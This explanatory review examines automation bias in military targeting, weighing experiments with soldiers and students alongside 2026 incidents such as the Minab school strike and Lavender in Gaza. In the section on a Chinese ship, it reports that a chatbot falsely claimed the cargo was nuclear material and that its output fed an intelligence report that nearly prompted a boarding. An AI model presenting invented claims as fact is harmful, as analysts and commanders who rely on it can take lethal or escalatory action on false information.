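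On this reading, civilians made about 78 changes from a wrong answer to a right one (796 minus 718) and 143 from right to wrong. People are usually more willing to change wrong answers than right ones, so the civilians must have started with considerably more right answers than wrong ones. Their first answers were probably more accurate than their practice scores suggest, perhaps because they had learned from the feedback. If 65% of their first answers were right, they would have changed about 28% of those right answers instead of 35%.

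All of this is reconstructed from summary figures, and a recount of the original data could correct it. The cadets followed wrong advice less often in every version of the calculation, so the direction of the main result is not in doubt.

### Comparison with the drone strikes

The cadets' 3.9% is not comparable with the 58.3% and 67.3% of identifications that participants reversed in the drone simulation. The drone figures cover only disagreements and include changes that corrected a mistake, while the cadets' figure covers all the easier rounds with AI advice and includes only changes for the worse.

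The gap is much smaller when both experiments are compared on the same kind of trials. Across all trials with advice, participants in the drone simulation changed about 30% of their answers in the laboratory and 35% online, compared with 23% in the nine-country survey and 14% among the cadets. The students in the drone simulation gave up about 53% of their right answers when the robot contradicted them. The equivalent estimate for the young civilians is around 30%.

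People therefore probably deferred less in the aircraft task, but there are several possible reasons. They had the features of the aircraft and a guide to compare them with, while the drone participants had only a fading memory of one symbol among eight. Feedback in the practice rounds had given them some idea of how good they were at the task. The adviser was also less impressive, as it often came with a warning that it was still in training, and it did not give advice a second time. Participants also had no missile to fire, so they may have cared less about the answer.

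### Why did the cadets do better?

*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (Defense One, 2026) credits the academy's teaching. All cadets learn the basics of AI, and West Point's academic theme in the year of the survey was humans and machines. But the researchers did not train anyone or compare cadets before and after a course, and they say they can't definitively prove that training was the cause.

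A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. A typical cadet had just learned from the practice rounds that they were right about three times in four, while a typical civilian had learned that they were right about half the time, so the civilian had much better reason to take advice.

The cadets also had less confidence in AI's accuracy than the civilians did. Among the cadets, those who disagreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 percentage points. Among the civilians, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 points. People who think more highly of their own accuracy and less highly of the machine's would be expected to keep their own answers, even without training to resist automation bias.

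Kahn and colleagues tried to allow for this by adjusting their regression for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The odds that a cadet would follow wrong advice were still only about 0.4 times a civilian's, and none of the other factors made a reliable difference. However, five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, since someone who guesses will get at least four right about 19% of the time. Adjusting for practice scores therefore probably removes only part of the effect of skill.

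The regression doesn't support the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets either, because people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets knew more about AI than the people in the nine-country survey's curve who relied on it too much. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly revised version of the index, and the young civilians 0.25. In the raw averages from the earlier survey, people did change their answers most often at around 0.2, and less often above that. But the curve that Horowitz and Kahn fitted after adjusting for other factors peaks at about 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' average. According to that curve, the cadets should have changed their answers slightly more often than the civilians.

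The two groups differed in other ways too. The cadets had got into a selective academy, and 59% of them had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36% of the civilians. The course director invited 529 cadets to volunteer for a tiny amount of course credit, and the 44.6% who completed the survey may have been unusually interested or conscientious.

Some of the civilians, by contrast, may not have been trying. Their practice scores were close to chance even though they had unlimited time, so perhaps they hadn't read the instructions properly. Someone clicking through a survey will change answers for no reason, which could look like deference to a machine. The civilians also came from nine countries, and the regression did not adjust for nationality.

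The comparison also spans three years, from 2022 to 2025. In that time, chatbots became an everyday tool for many students, who had time to learn that AI makes mistakes. Kahn and colleagues accept that this explains some of the cadets' higher scores on the AI index. They defend the comparison by arguing that the average person still knows little about AI and would answer today much as in 2022. That may be true of the average person, but it is harder to believe of people under 26 who have been to university.

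The cadets' result is also based on only 20 errors. The researchers' uncertainty range for the error rate on trials with wrong advice is 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians. The ranges do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, nearly half of the cadets advised by a robot changed their choice, so military education does not seem to make people generally hard to influence. But their dilemma had no right answer to check. The West Point cadets may have resisted the advice mainly because they could see the aircraft and knew how to identify it.

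Even if training explains the result, the result may not apply to other soldiers. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' preparation is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A fairer test would be to give some cadets a course on AI and others a different course, then compare how each group responds to wrong advice.

### Soldiers who distrust the machine

Two experiments with other armed forces found no automation bias. In one, published as *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky also describes the experiment in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026).

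Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. Shereshevsky concludes that legal scholars have been too quick to assume that soldiers will approve a machine's recommendations without scrutiny, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

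The comparison shows which source the soldiers preferred, but not whether they approved too many bad strikes. If they approved 80% of unjustified strikes proposed by a human and 70% of those proposed by a machine, they would seem averse to algorithms but would still accept most of the machine's mistakes. Closing the gap with extra detail doesn't mean that people judged the strikes better, because detail can make bad recommendations more convincing as well as good ones.

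Participants in the second experiment could watch the target themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of about 20 seconds each. The cadets played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and clicked on a person to shoot them. Their orders were to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some people in the clips carried a weapon and others a camera or a phone. The researchers added labels like those from image-recognition software to some clips, and made some of the labels wrong.

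The labels had no detectable effect on whether the cadets made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets relied on what they could see for themselves. The researchers had also warned the cadets that the labels might be inaccurate, which may have led some to ignore them.

However, the cadets did not always judge correctly by eye. In the first set of clips, a person came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera. If the published coefficients are log-odds, cadets who saw the higher-resolution version made the right choice about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person had a camera. That would mean they shot most of the people with cameras, and accurate labels did little or nothing to stop them. In the second set of clips, cadets were right about 95% of the time, so the labels had little room to improve or worsen their choices.

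The experiment had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Neither this experiment nor the Israeli one included civilians, so they can't show whether military training made the difference. They do suggest that soldiers who can examine a target and know that the software makes mistakes may ignore its advice, even when the advice is right.

There is less evidence about senior officers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, some human control and international oversight. These attitudes concern imagined systems, and an officer who holds them might still accept a wrong recommendation from a real one.

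## How do the machine's reliability and the pressure of time change what people do?

People seem to check a machine less when it has usually been right, which makes its occasional mistakes easier to miss. They also tend to rely on it more when they are short of time, which improves their decisions if the machine is accurate but worsens them otherwise. The drone simulation could not show either effect, because the robot's advice was always random and participants had no time limit. Other researchers have varied both reliability and time pressure, often with software that was right about 80% of the time.

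### Choosing targets with an aid that is usually right

In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012), 100 people saw a simulated battlefield map with three enemy units, six friendly artillery units and a friendly headquarters. Participants had 10 seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy and the artillery unit that should attack it. Rules about distance determined the right answer. For instance, an enemy closer to headquarters was more dangerous, and artillery could attack only within 20 kilometres.

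Participants did the first 50 trials without help. In the remaining trials, software recommended a pairing of enemy and artillery unit. Its recommendations were always right for the first 50 of these trials and right 80% of the time for the last 200. The researchers told participants only that the advice was highly but not perfectly reliable. Participants could check a recommendation by pressing a button that displayed the distances between the units involved, though this used up some of their 10 seconds.

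The researchers chose participants with one of two combinations of gene variants thought to affect the balance of dopamine and norepinephrine, two chemical messengers in the brain. They expected people with relatively more dopamine to resist bad advice better.

| Share of decisions that were right | More dopamine | Less dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Advice always right | 94.0% | 93.6% |
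| Advice right 80% of the time: trials with right advice | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Advice right 80% of the time: trials with wrong advice | 86.5% | 75.4% |

Wrong advice did much less damage here than in the drone simulation, where the students gave up about half of their right answers when the robot contradicted them. Following the software's mistake was only one way to get a trial wrong, so the two groups followed wrong advice in at most 14% and 25% of cases. Both groups had the map in front of them and had practised until they were right at least 70% of the time or had done a second round of practice.

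Parasuraman and colleagues measure automation bias as the difference in performance between trials with right and wrong advice. This difference was 15 points in the group with less dopamine, but it combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. When the software was wrong, that group did only about 7 points worse than it had without advice, and the other group did slightly better than it had alone. This comparison is also imperfect, because the unaided trials came first and participants had more practice by the time they received wrong advice.

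The genetic result needs more caution than the rest. The researchers ask for a replication in a larger sample, and they note that other genes once linked to working memory have turned out to have weak and inconsistent effects. Whatever the cause, the two groups matched each other both without help and with perfect help but were 11 points apart when the help was wrong, a difference that an average across both groups would hide.

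### Why a run of good advice hides the next mistake

Participants almost never pressed the button to check a recommendation during the 50 trials in which the software was always right. Once it began making mistakes, the more resistant group checked wrong recommendations more than twice as often as the other group did, although both groups checked right ones equally rarely. Nobody could know in advance which recommendations were wrong, so people must have noticed something odd on the map before checking, and someone who has stopped looking closely has no reason to become suspicious.

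It is also reasonable to check less after a long run of good advice. Suppose a person starts with no idea how often an aid fails and assumes that its failure rate is constant. After *n* right recommendations in a row, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one is wrong is:

1 / (*n* + 2)

After 50 right recommendations, the estimated failure rate is about 2%, so a person would expect to make about 50 checks to find one mistake. If the aid then starts to fail 20% of the time, five checks would be enough to find one on average, but the earlier successes keep the person's estimate too low. After 50 more trials with 10 failures, the estimate is (10 + 1) / (100 + 2), or 11%, about half the true rate.

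That calculation assumes the person notices every failure. An unchecked error looks like a correct answer, so the person counts it as a success. If the person notices only half of the 10 failures, the estimate falls to 6%. Checking less therefore makes the aid look more reliable, which seems to justify checking even less.

Every participant went through the perfect run, so the experiment does not prove that it caused any of the later errors. Testing that would have required a comparison group that started with the 80% aid. The battlefield task was not new in 2012, since Rovira and colleagues had used it in 2007 to study the effects of imperfect advice. Later researchers cite their work as evidence that failures can have worse consequences when a system is usually reliable.

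Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared reliable and unreliable advice directly in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. They had 36 students classify shapes as circles or ellipses, some easy to tell apart and some hard. Each student did one session without help, one with an aid that was right 82% of the time and one with an aid that was right 50% of the time, in an order that varied between students. Students were clearly less accurate when the 82% aid was wrong than when it was right. With the 50% aid, their accuracy did not reliably differ between right and wrong suggestions, presumably because they had learned to ignore the aid.

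Zhang and colleagues probably understate the effect. They excluded four students, a ninth of the sample, who were right less than half the time on hard shapes when the 82% reliable aid was wrong. They reasoned that these students were not really doing the task. That may be true, but these students also seemed to follow the reliable aid's mistakes most often.

People can also notice that a machine has become less reliable and still miss its errors. The researchers describe an earlier experiment on X-ray screening, in which the aid's accuracy started at 60%, 80% or 100% and then settled at 80%. Participants adjusted their estimates of its reliability, and those who had expected the most from the aid were the most sensitive to the change. But another study the researchers describe found no evidence that people who adjusted their estimates this way did the task better or caught more of the aid's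 failures.

### Telling people the error rate

If people are slow to learn how reliable a machine is, an obvious remedy is to tell them. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested this with a device meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. Bryant (2009) describes the device in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a report for Canada's defence research agency. A unit on the soldier's gun sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier whose transponder is broken.

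The chance that someone who sends no reply is an enemy depends on who else is nearby. Suppose nine out of ten friendly transponders work. Among 50 enemies and 50 friendly soldiers, 55 people will send no reply, and 91% of them will be enemies. Among 10 enemies, 60 friendly soldiers and 30 civilians, 46 people will send no reply, and only 22% of them will be enemies. The device works equally well in both places, but a soldier who took silence to mean the same thing in the second as in the first would mostly be shooting at friendly soldiers and civilians.

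Wang and colleagues measured reliance by comparing how ready people were to shoot with how ready they should have been, given the chance that a target was an enemy and the experiment's rewards and penalties. Participants had trouble estimating the system's reliability on their own. When the researchers told them the true figure, both their trust and their reliance became more appropriate. According to Bryant, participants' beliefs about reliability were related to their trust, and their trust was related to their reliance, but beliefs and reliance had no strong direct link. A later experiment in the same project varied how the device displayed its reliability. A graphic that faded as reliability fell helped participants tell friend from enemy, and they relied on the device more appropriately when it displayed its reliability together with its identification of the target.

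A more recent study of mine detection found a smaller benefit. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people, mostly students, to look for mines in sonar images of the seabed. Half of the images contained one. In two blocks of 100 images, software drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It was right 83% of the time in both blocks, but made different kinds of mistake. (The last two rows of the table follow from the counts above them.)

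| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Mines missed in 50 images with one | 11 | 5 |
| Chance of a mine if the software marks one | 87% | 79% |
| Chance of no mine if it marks nothing | 80% | 88% |

In the second block, someone who knew these figures would give less weight to a rectangle and more weight to its absence. The researchers told half the participants whether the false alarm rate was high or low, and gave them a number. The rest had to work out the rate without feedback.

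Participants who had not been told became more willing to report a mine when the software raised more false alarms, so they were following it to some extent. Those who had been told behaved much the same in both blocks. Disclosure raised their trust in the software but did not make them better at telling a mine from an empty seabed. Participants overall were right about 81% to 82% of the time with the software and 84% in a later block without it, when they had had more practice, so the software gave them no clear benefit by the end of the session.

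The information they received was also slightly misleading. The script gave the false alarm rate as 24% or 12% of "the trials", but those were the rates for images without a mine. Across all images the rates were 12% and 6%. The script also gave no figure for missed mines, which are more dangerous for a ship than false alarms. If only one image in a hundred had contained a mine, as may be more realistic at sea, only 4% of the rectangles in the second block would have marked a real one.

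Telling people how reliable a machine is may not lead them to judge its reliability accurately. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse task in which researchers told people that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, although it was 75% reliable for everyone. After using the aid, those who had heard the true figure underestimated its reliability, while those who had heard 90% gave more accurate estimates. People often expect machines to be perfect, and may lower their estimates too much after each mistake they see.

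However it is worded, an overall error rate can help someone decide whether to follow a machine in general, but not which of its answers to reject. If a person and an aid are each right 80% of the time, knowing the aid's figure alone won't make the person more accurate. To improve, the person needs a way to recognise when the aid is likely to fail.

### Is there a reliability below which an aid does harm?

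A 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon is the usual source for the claim that an aid needs to be right at least 70% to 75% of the time. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, a less reliable aid may lead to more errors and perhaps to worse performance than no aid.

A simple model shows why some such threshold should exist, and why it should not be the same for everyone. Let *p* be the chance that a person is right without help and *q* the chance that the machine is right, with unrelated errors. Let *f* be the share of disagreements in which the person gives way, and assume that they can't tell their good answers from their bad ones. The aid then changes their accuracy by:

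*f*(*q* − *p*)

The earlier rule for switching implies that the aid does harm whenever it is less accurate than the person, and that the harm grows with how often the person defers to it. Someone who is right 60% of the time can benefit from a machine that is right 65% of the time, but an expert who is right 95% of the time will do worse by deferring to one that is right 90% of the time. For the students in the drone simulation, *p* was about 72%, *q* was 50% and *f* was 58%, so the formula predicts a loss of about 13 points. They actually lost about 9, because they gave up wrong answers somewhat more readily than right ones.

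The experiment with the shapes is a good test of the threshold because one of its aids was right only 50% of the time. Students took longer to answer with this aid than without help, but the researchers detected no loss of accuracy, and the difference was only about one percentage point even on hard shapes. A student who was right 90% of the time and gave way to the aid in half of all disagreements would have lost 20 points, so *f* must have been close to zero.

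The drone robot was just as unreliable as this aid, but its users lost 9 points. The results probably differ because the students who classified shapes learned after each of 400 trials whether they had been right, and could still see the shape while they decided. A threshold based only on the machine's accuracy leaves this out. Whether an aid that guesses is a nuisance or does serious damage can depend on whether people know that it guesses or think it is good.

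Students benefited from this knowledge only when they used one aid for a steady run of trials. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomly mixed trials with the 82% aid, the 50% aid and no aid, though each aid still had its own picture on the screen. A wrong suggestion on a hard shape then lowered accuracy whichever aid gave it. The researchers suggest that students struggled to track which aid was which and judged each suggestion separately. Average accuracy with the 50% aid was still not reliably lower than without help. The researchers caution that they used only four shapes, so the result may not hold for richer tasks.

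Another way to look for a threshold is to weigh what people gain from right advice against what they lose from wrong advice. In Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, an air traffic control experiment, people were more accurate than without help when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. If these gains and losses stayed the same at every level of reliability, the aid would break even at:

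loss / (gain + loss)

In the battlefield experiment, right advice raised the accuracy of the group with less dopamine by 8.1 points over their unaided trials, and wrong advice lowered it by 7.1 points. For that group, advice breaks even when it is right about 47% of the time. The other group lost nothing from wrong advice, so they have no such threshold. But if practice alone would have raised the first group's unaided accuracy by three points, the gain shrinks to 5.1 points, the loss grows to 10.1 and the threshold rises to 66%. A figure this sensitive to the effect of practice can't serve as a general standard. Neither can 70% to 75%, because the mine-detection software was well above that range and participants using it still did no better than they later did alone.

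### Less time to look and less time to decide

The drone simulation limited how long participants could look, but not how long they could think. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, used similar pressure. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After the faces disappeared, participants gave a first answer, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

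The system's advice made participants more accurate at every viewing time and helped most when they saw the faces most briefly, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy at every viewing time. The system made only two mistakes in each block of 26 pairs, so the evidence about wrong advice comes from very few trials per person. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces showed the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant.

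In the formula above, the benefit of a good aid grows when *p* falls, even if *f* stays the same, so a larger improvement does not necessarily mean that people were more willing to defer. Suppose people give way in half of all disagreements with a system that is right 92.3% of the time. If a shorter look reduces their own accuracy from 75% to 65%, the gain from the system rises from about 9 percentage points to about 14, even though they give way just as often.

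Participants also remained less accurate on average than the system alone, so overall they relied on it too little, even though they accepted some of its mistakes.

The effect of a decision deadline depends on the task. The aircraft experiments set limits of 10 and 7 seconds, but had no untimed rounds with advice for comparison. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people searched for targets in a simulated drone task with an aid whose reliability varied. Those under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid than those who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. This dependence improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable.

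A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, reports that operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. The extra time gave them more opportunity to reject good advice. Operators under time pressure tended to follow the aid's advice and did as well as the aid alone or better.

These results do not make time pressure a safeguard, because its effect depends on how reliable the machine is. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and gives way to the machine in 30% of disagreements when unhurried and 60% when hurried. If the machine is right 90% of the time, giving way raises the person's accuracy by 6 percentage points when unhurried and 12 when hurried. If the machine only guesses, accuracy falls by the same amounts. A hurried person also has less chance to find out which kind of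 machine they have.

People may also use a machine more often without giving it more authority. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants match missiles to missions and tightened the timing towards the end. Under pressure, participants used the automated planning tool significantly more often, but their approach to the problem did not change significantly. Asking for a machine's help is also a weaker sign of reliance than accepting its answer over one's own.

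An aid does not always make up for lost time, either. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, time pressure reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, mainly because people missed more target items. Across both levels of time pressure, people were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). By contrast, Hua and colleagues describe a medical search task in which a highly reliable aid offset some of the harm from time pressure. People searched the images less when they were both hurried and aided. This saves time if the aid is right, but leaves people with less evidence to catch its mistakes.

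Difficulty has some of the same effects as a deadline. In the first experiment with shapes, the gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions was about 8 points on hard shapes and 4 on easy ones. The impression of difficulty may be enough. Zhang and colleagues cite a visual search study in which people used an aid more when the researchers labelled the task as difficult, whether or not it was. But people relied more on themselves when a task labelled as difficult also carried a higher reward. If the same held for lethal decisions, high stakes might partly offset the tendency to rely on an aid when a task is hard, but a small payment for finding a target is a poor proxy for the stakes of a decision to kill.

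### Twenty-four hours awake

Military operators often have to make these judgements when they are tired. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 active-duty personnel trained to find threats on the sea floor. The participants searched sonar images at 7 in the morning, 6 in the evening, half past midnight and 7 the next morning, staying awake throughout. In three of the four sessions, software circled possible targets and participants accepted or rejected each one. In one of the first two sessions, they worked without the software. The software's error rates are secret, but the researchers matched them to those of systems in use.

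Fatigue did not make participants accept more of the software's mistakes. They accepted about 27% of its wrong cues when rested and 23% after a night awake, a difference that could be due to chance. They found about 79% of the main targets when rested and 78% when tired, but they finished faster when tired, in 73 minutes on average instead of 103.

The change was in participants' confidence, which they rated from 1 to 5 for each detection. It stayed at around 3.6 for real targets, but for false alarms it rose from 2.11 when participants were rested to 2.46 in the last session. These false alarms included both their own mistakes and wrong cues they had accepted. The chance that a real target was rated higher than a false alarm, counting ties as half, fell from 75% to 70%, where 50% would mean the ratings did not help tell the two apart.

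Commanders use such ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy a suspected threat. Tired operators in this experiment made no more false alarms than rested ones, but each of their false alarms was a little more likely to look like a real find. The statistical evidence for this increase is moderate and comes from a small group, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Participants' trust in the software fell over the same period, from 3.40 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale, although they kept accepting its cues at about the same rate. Smith and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to fatigue. But the sessions in which participants were tired always came last, after they had experienced more of the software's false alarms, and that experience alone could have lowered their trust.

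The steady performance through the night can't be attributed to the software. It did not improve detection when participants were rested, with hit rates of 79.4% with it and 78.7% without. No one did the task without it when tired. In an earlier study by the same group, operators kept up their performance through a similar night without software. The researchers think training and experience are the more likely explanation.

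## What has happened in real military operations?

Military software has contributed to several mistakes, but the public evidence rarely shows whether people trusted it too much. The best-documented case is from 2003, when a US crew trained to trust the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British jet. In 2026, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship, probably because an analyst trusted a chatbot. The bombing of an Iranian school that same year is harder to judge, because the error began in an old database and officials give different accounts of what the software did.

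| | What the system produced | Time to decide | Is overtrust shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | Correct data on a climbing airliner | Under four minutes | No, the crew misread or rejected the data |
| British Tornado, 2003 | The label "missile" for a friendly jet | About one minute | Yes, though mainly in the crew's training |
| Lavender in Gaza, from 2023 | Names of suspected militants | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | Reported, but the Israeli military disputes it |
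| School in Minab, 2026 | A military label from outdated records | Unknown | Suspected |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | A false claim about nuclear cargo | Unknown | Strongly suspected |

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the error for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*, an analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear material. The analyst then also used AI to write the report.

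*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a US operation that officials called off after they looked more closely at an intelligence report and found that AI had written at least part of it. By then, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military planes were in the air. The account comes from CNN, which cited four anonymous sources. One of them said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. It is unclear which chatbot the analyst used and what the ship was carrying.

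Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. Automation bias seems likely in the analyst's case, since the analyst presumably could have compared the chatbot's answer with the intelligence it was supposed to assess. But nobody has explained what the analyst checked or how much time they had. Analysts are reportedly under pressure to send out reports faster with AI, so this one may have had doubts and sent the report anyway.

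It is less clear whether the officers who prepared to board the ship overtrusted a machine. If they didn't know that the claim came from a chatbot, they were trusting a colleague. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher who used to be an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources. She said AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. A reader of the finished report may not have had a warning like the one the robot gave in the drone simulation.

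Human reviewers caught the error, but only at a late stage. US officials told CNN that the military had run into other AI hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that the strike killed 168 children and 14 adults. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

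Most of what is known about the official findings comes from anonymous sources. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. An independent investigation reached US Central Command, the regional headquarters, in April, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a strike of this importance. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

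The leaked accounts agree that the data was out of date. The school building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. Between 2013 and 2016, it was fenced off from the base, and satellite images later showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the military develop targets, still coded the building as a military site in the data it passed to Central Command. Officers there used that data to create the strike coordinates.

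According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

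The same kind of mistake has happened without AI. In 1999, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA, working from old maps, had mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. According to The New York Times, military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

### What Maven did, and what people expected of it

The Maven Smart System, which helps staff identify targets and plan strikes, includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Accounts differ on how much of the targeting in Iran the software did. The Decoder reports that Claude, working within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

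Neither account shows that the software picked out the school. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the compound was probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades. Investigators considered whether AI or other software was to blame, and officials told The New York Times in March that this was unlikely. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have turned up the school. That may be true of a system that someone had asked to check the site, but it doesn't show what Maven did with the entry it had.

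Later reporting has made the software's role less clear. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that warnings in the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly called for outdated intelligence to be verified again. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. If so, the commanders overrode a correct warning instead of deferring to a machine, which is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias.

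According to Erfan's summary of what Bloomberg's sources said, some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Anyone who took the lack of an alert to mean that the intelligence was sound made an error of omission.

Both accounts could be true. The warnings may have appeared in a different program from Maven, or they may have shown only the age of an entry, without any evidence that the building had changed. Warnings are also easy to dismiss when they are common. If half the entries for Iran carried one, the school's warning would hardly have stood out.

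The findings summarised in Erfan's article list overreliance on AI as one failure among several, so the headline, which says the Pentagon blames AI, overstates them. The Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the site before the strike.

It is not known how long anyone spent checking the school. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That average doesn't show how long each review took, because many people worked in parallel and fixed sites were on lists before the war. Normally, reviewers would look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and could request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had requested one.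 It is also unclear whether Central Command used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip that step on the first day of a campaign.

After the strike, Palantir, which makes Maven, added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The company told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The new functions do not disprove this, since a company can add a check it never promised to provide. To be useful, they would also need access to the right records. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database, so a check of the official entry alone would still have missed the analyst's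 2019 note.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war that began in October 2023, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, and sources said the main check was confirming that the target was male. According to Keating, the magazine also claimed that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that the system erred up to 10% of the time.

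According to the magazine, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The 10% figure is therefore a share of the people marked, not of everyone the system assessed or of those killed in strikes. If the sample was typical, about 3,700 of 37,000 names would have been wrong, and checking that the target was male could have caught very few of them.

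If the accounts are accurate, officers relied on Lavender with very little checking, but this doesn't show that they thought it was better than it was. According to the magazine, the army knew the error rate and gave officers broad permission to adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. The fault would then lie with the people who decided that one error in ten was acceptable. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that require too much trust.

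Under the earlier rule for firing, a 90% chance that the target is a militant justifies a strike only if killing the wrong person is less than nine times as bad as sparing a militant. That comparison leaves out everyone else in the building. The magazine also reported that officers could accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a single junior militant, so identifying him correctly would not have protected his family or neighbours.

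The Israeli military disputed this description in a statement *The Guardian* published at the time. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could lawfully attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* also describes a fuller process than a 20-second check. In its account, analysts received intelligence reports that drew on Lavender and another system, the Gospel, and decided whether something qualified as a target. They then passed their decision to a more senior intelligence officer, who could confirm the strike. But both stages could have been quick, and busy officers may have skipped an independent examination even if the rules required one. Records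 of how long each review took and how many names the reviewers rejected would be better evidence than either side's description.

### Two older shootdowns

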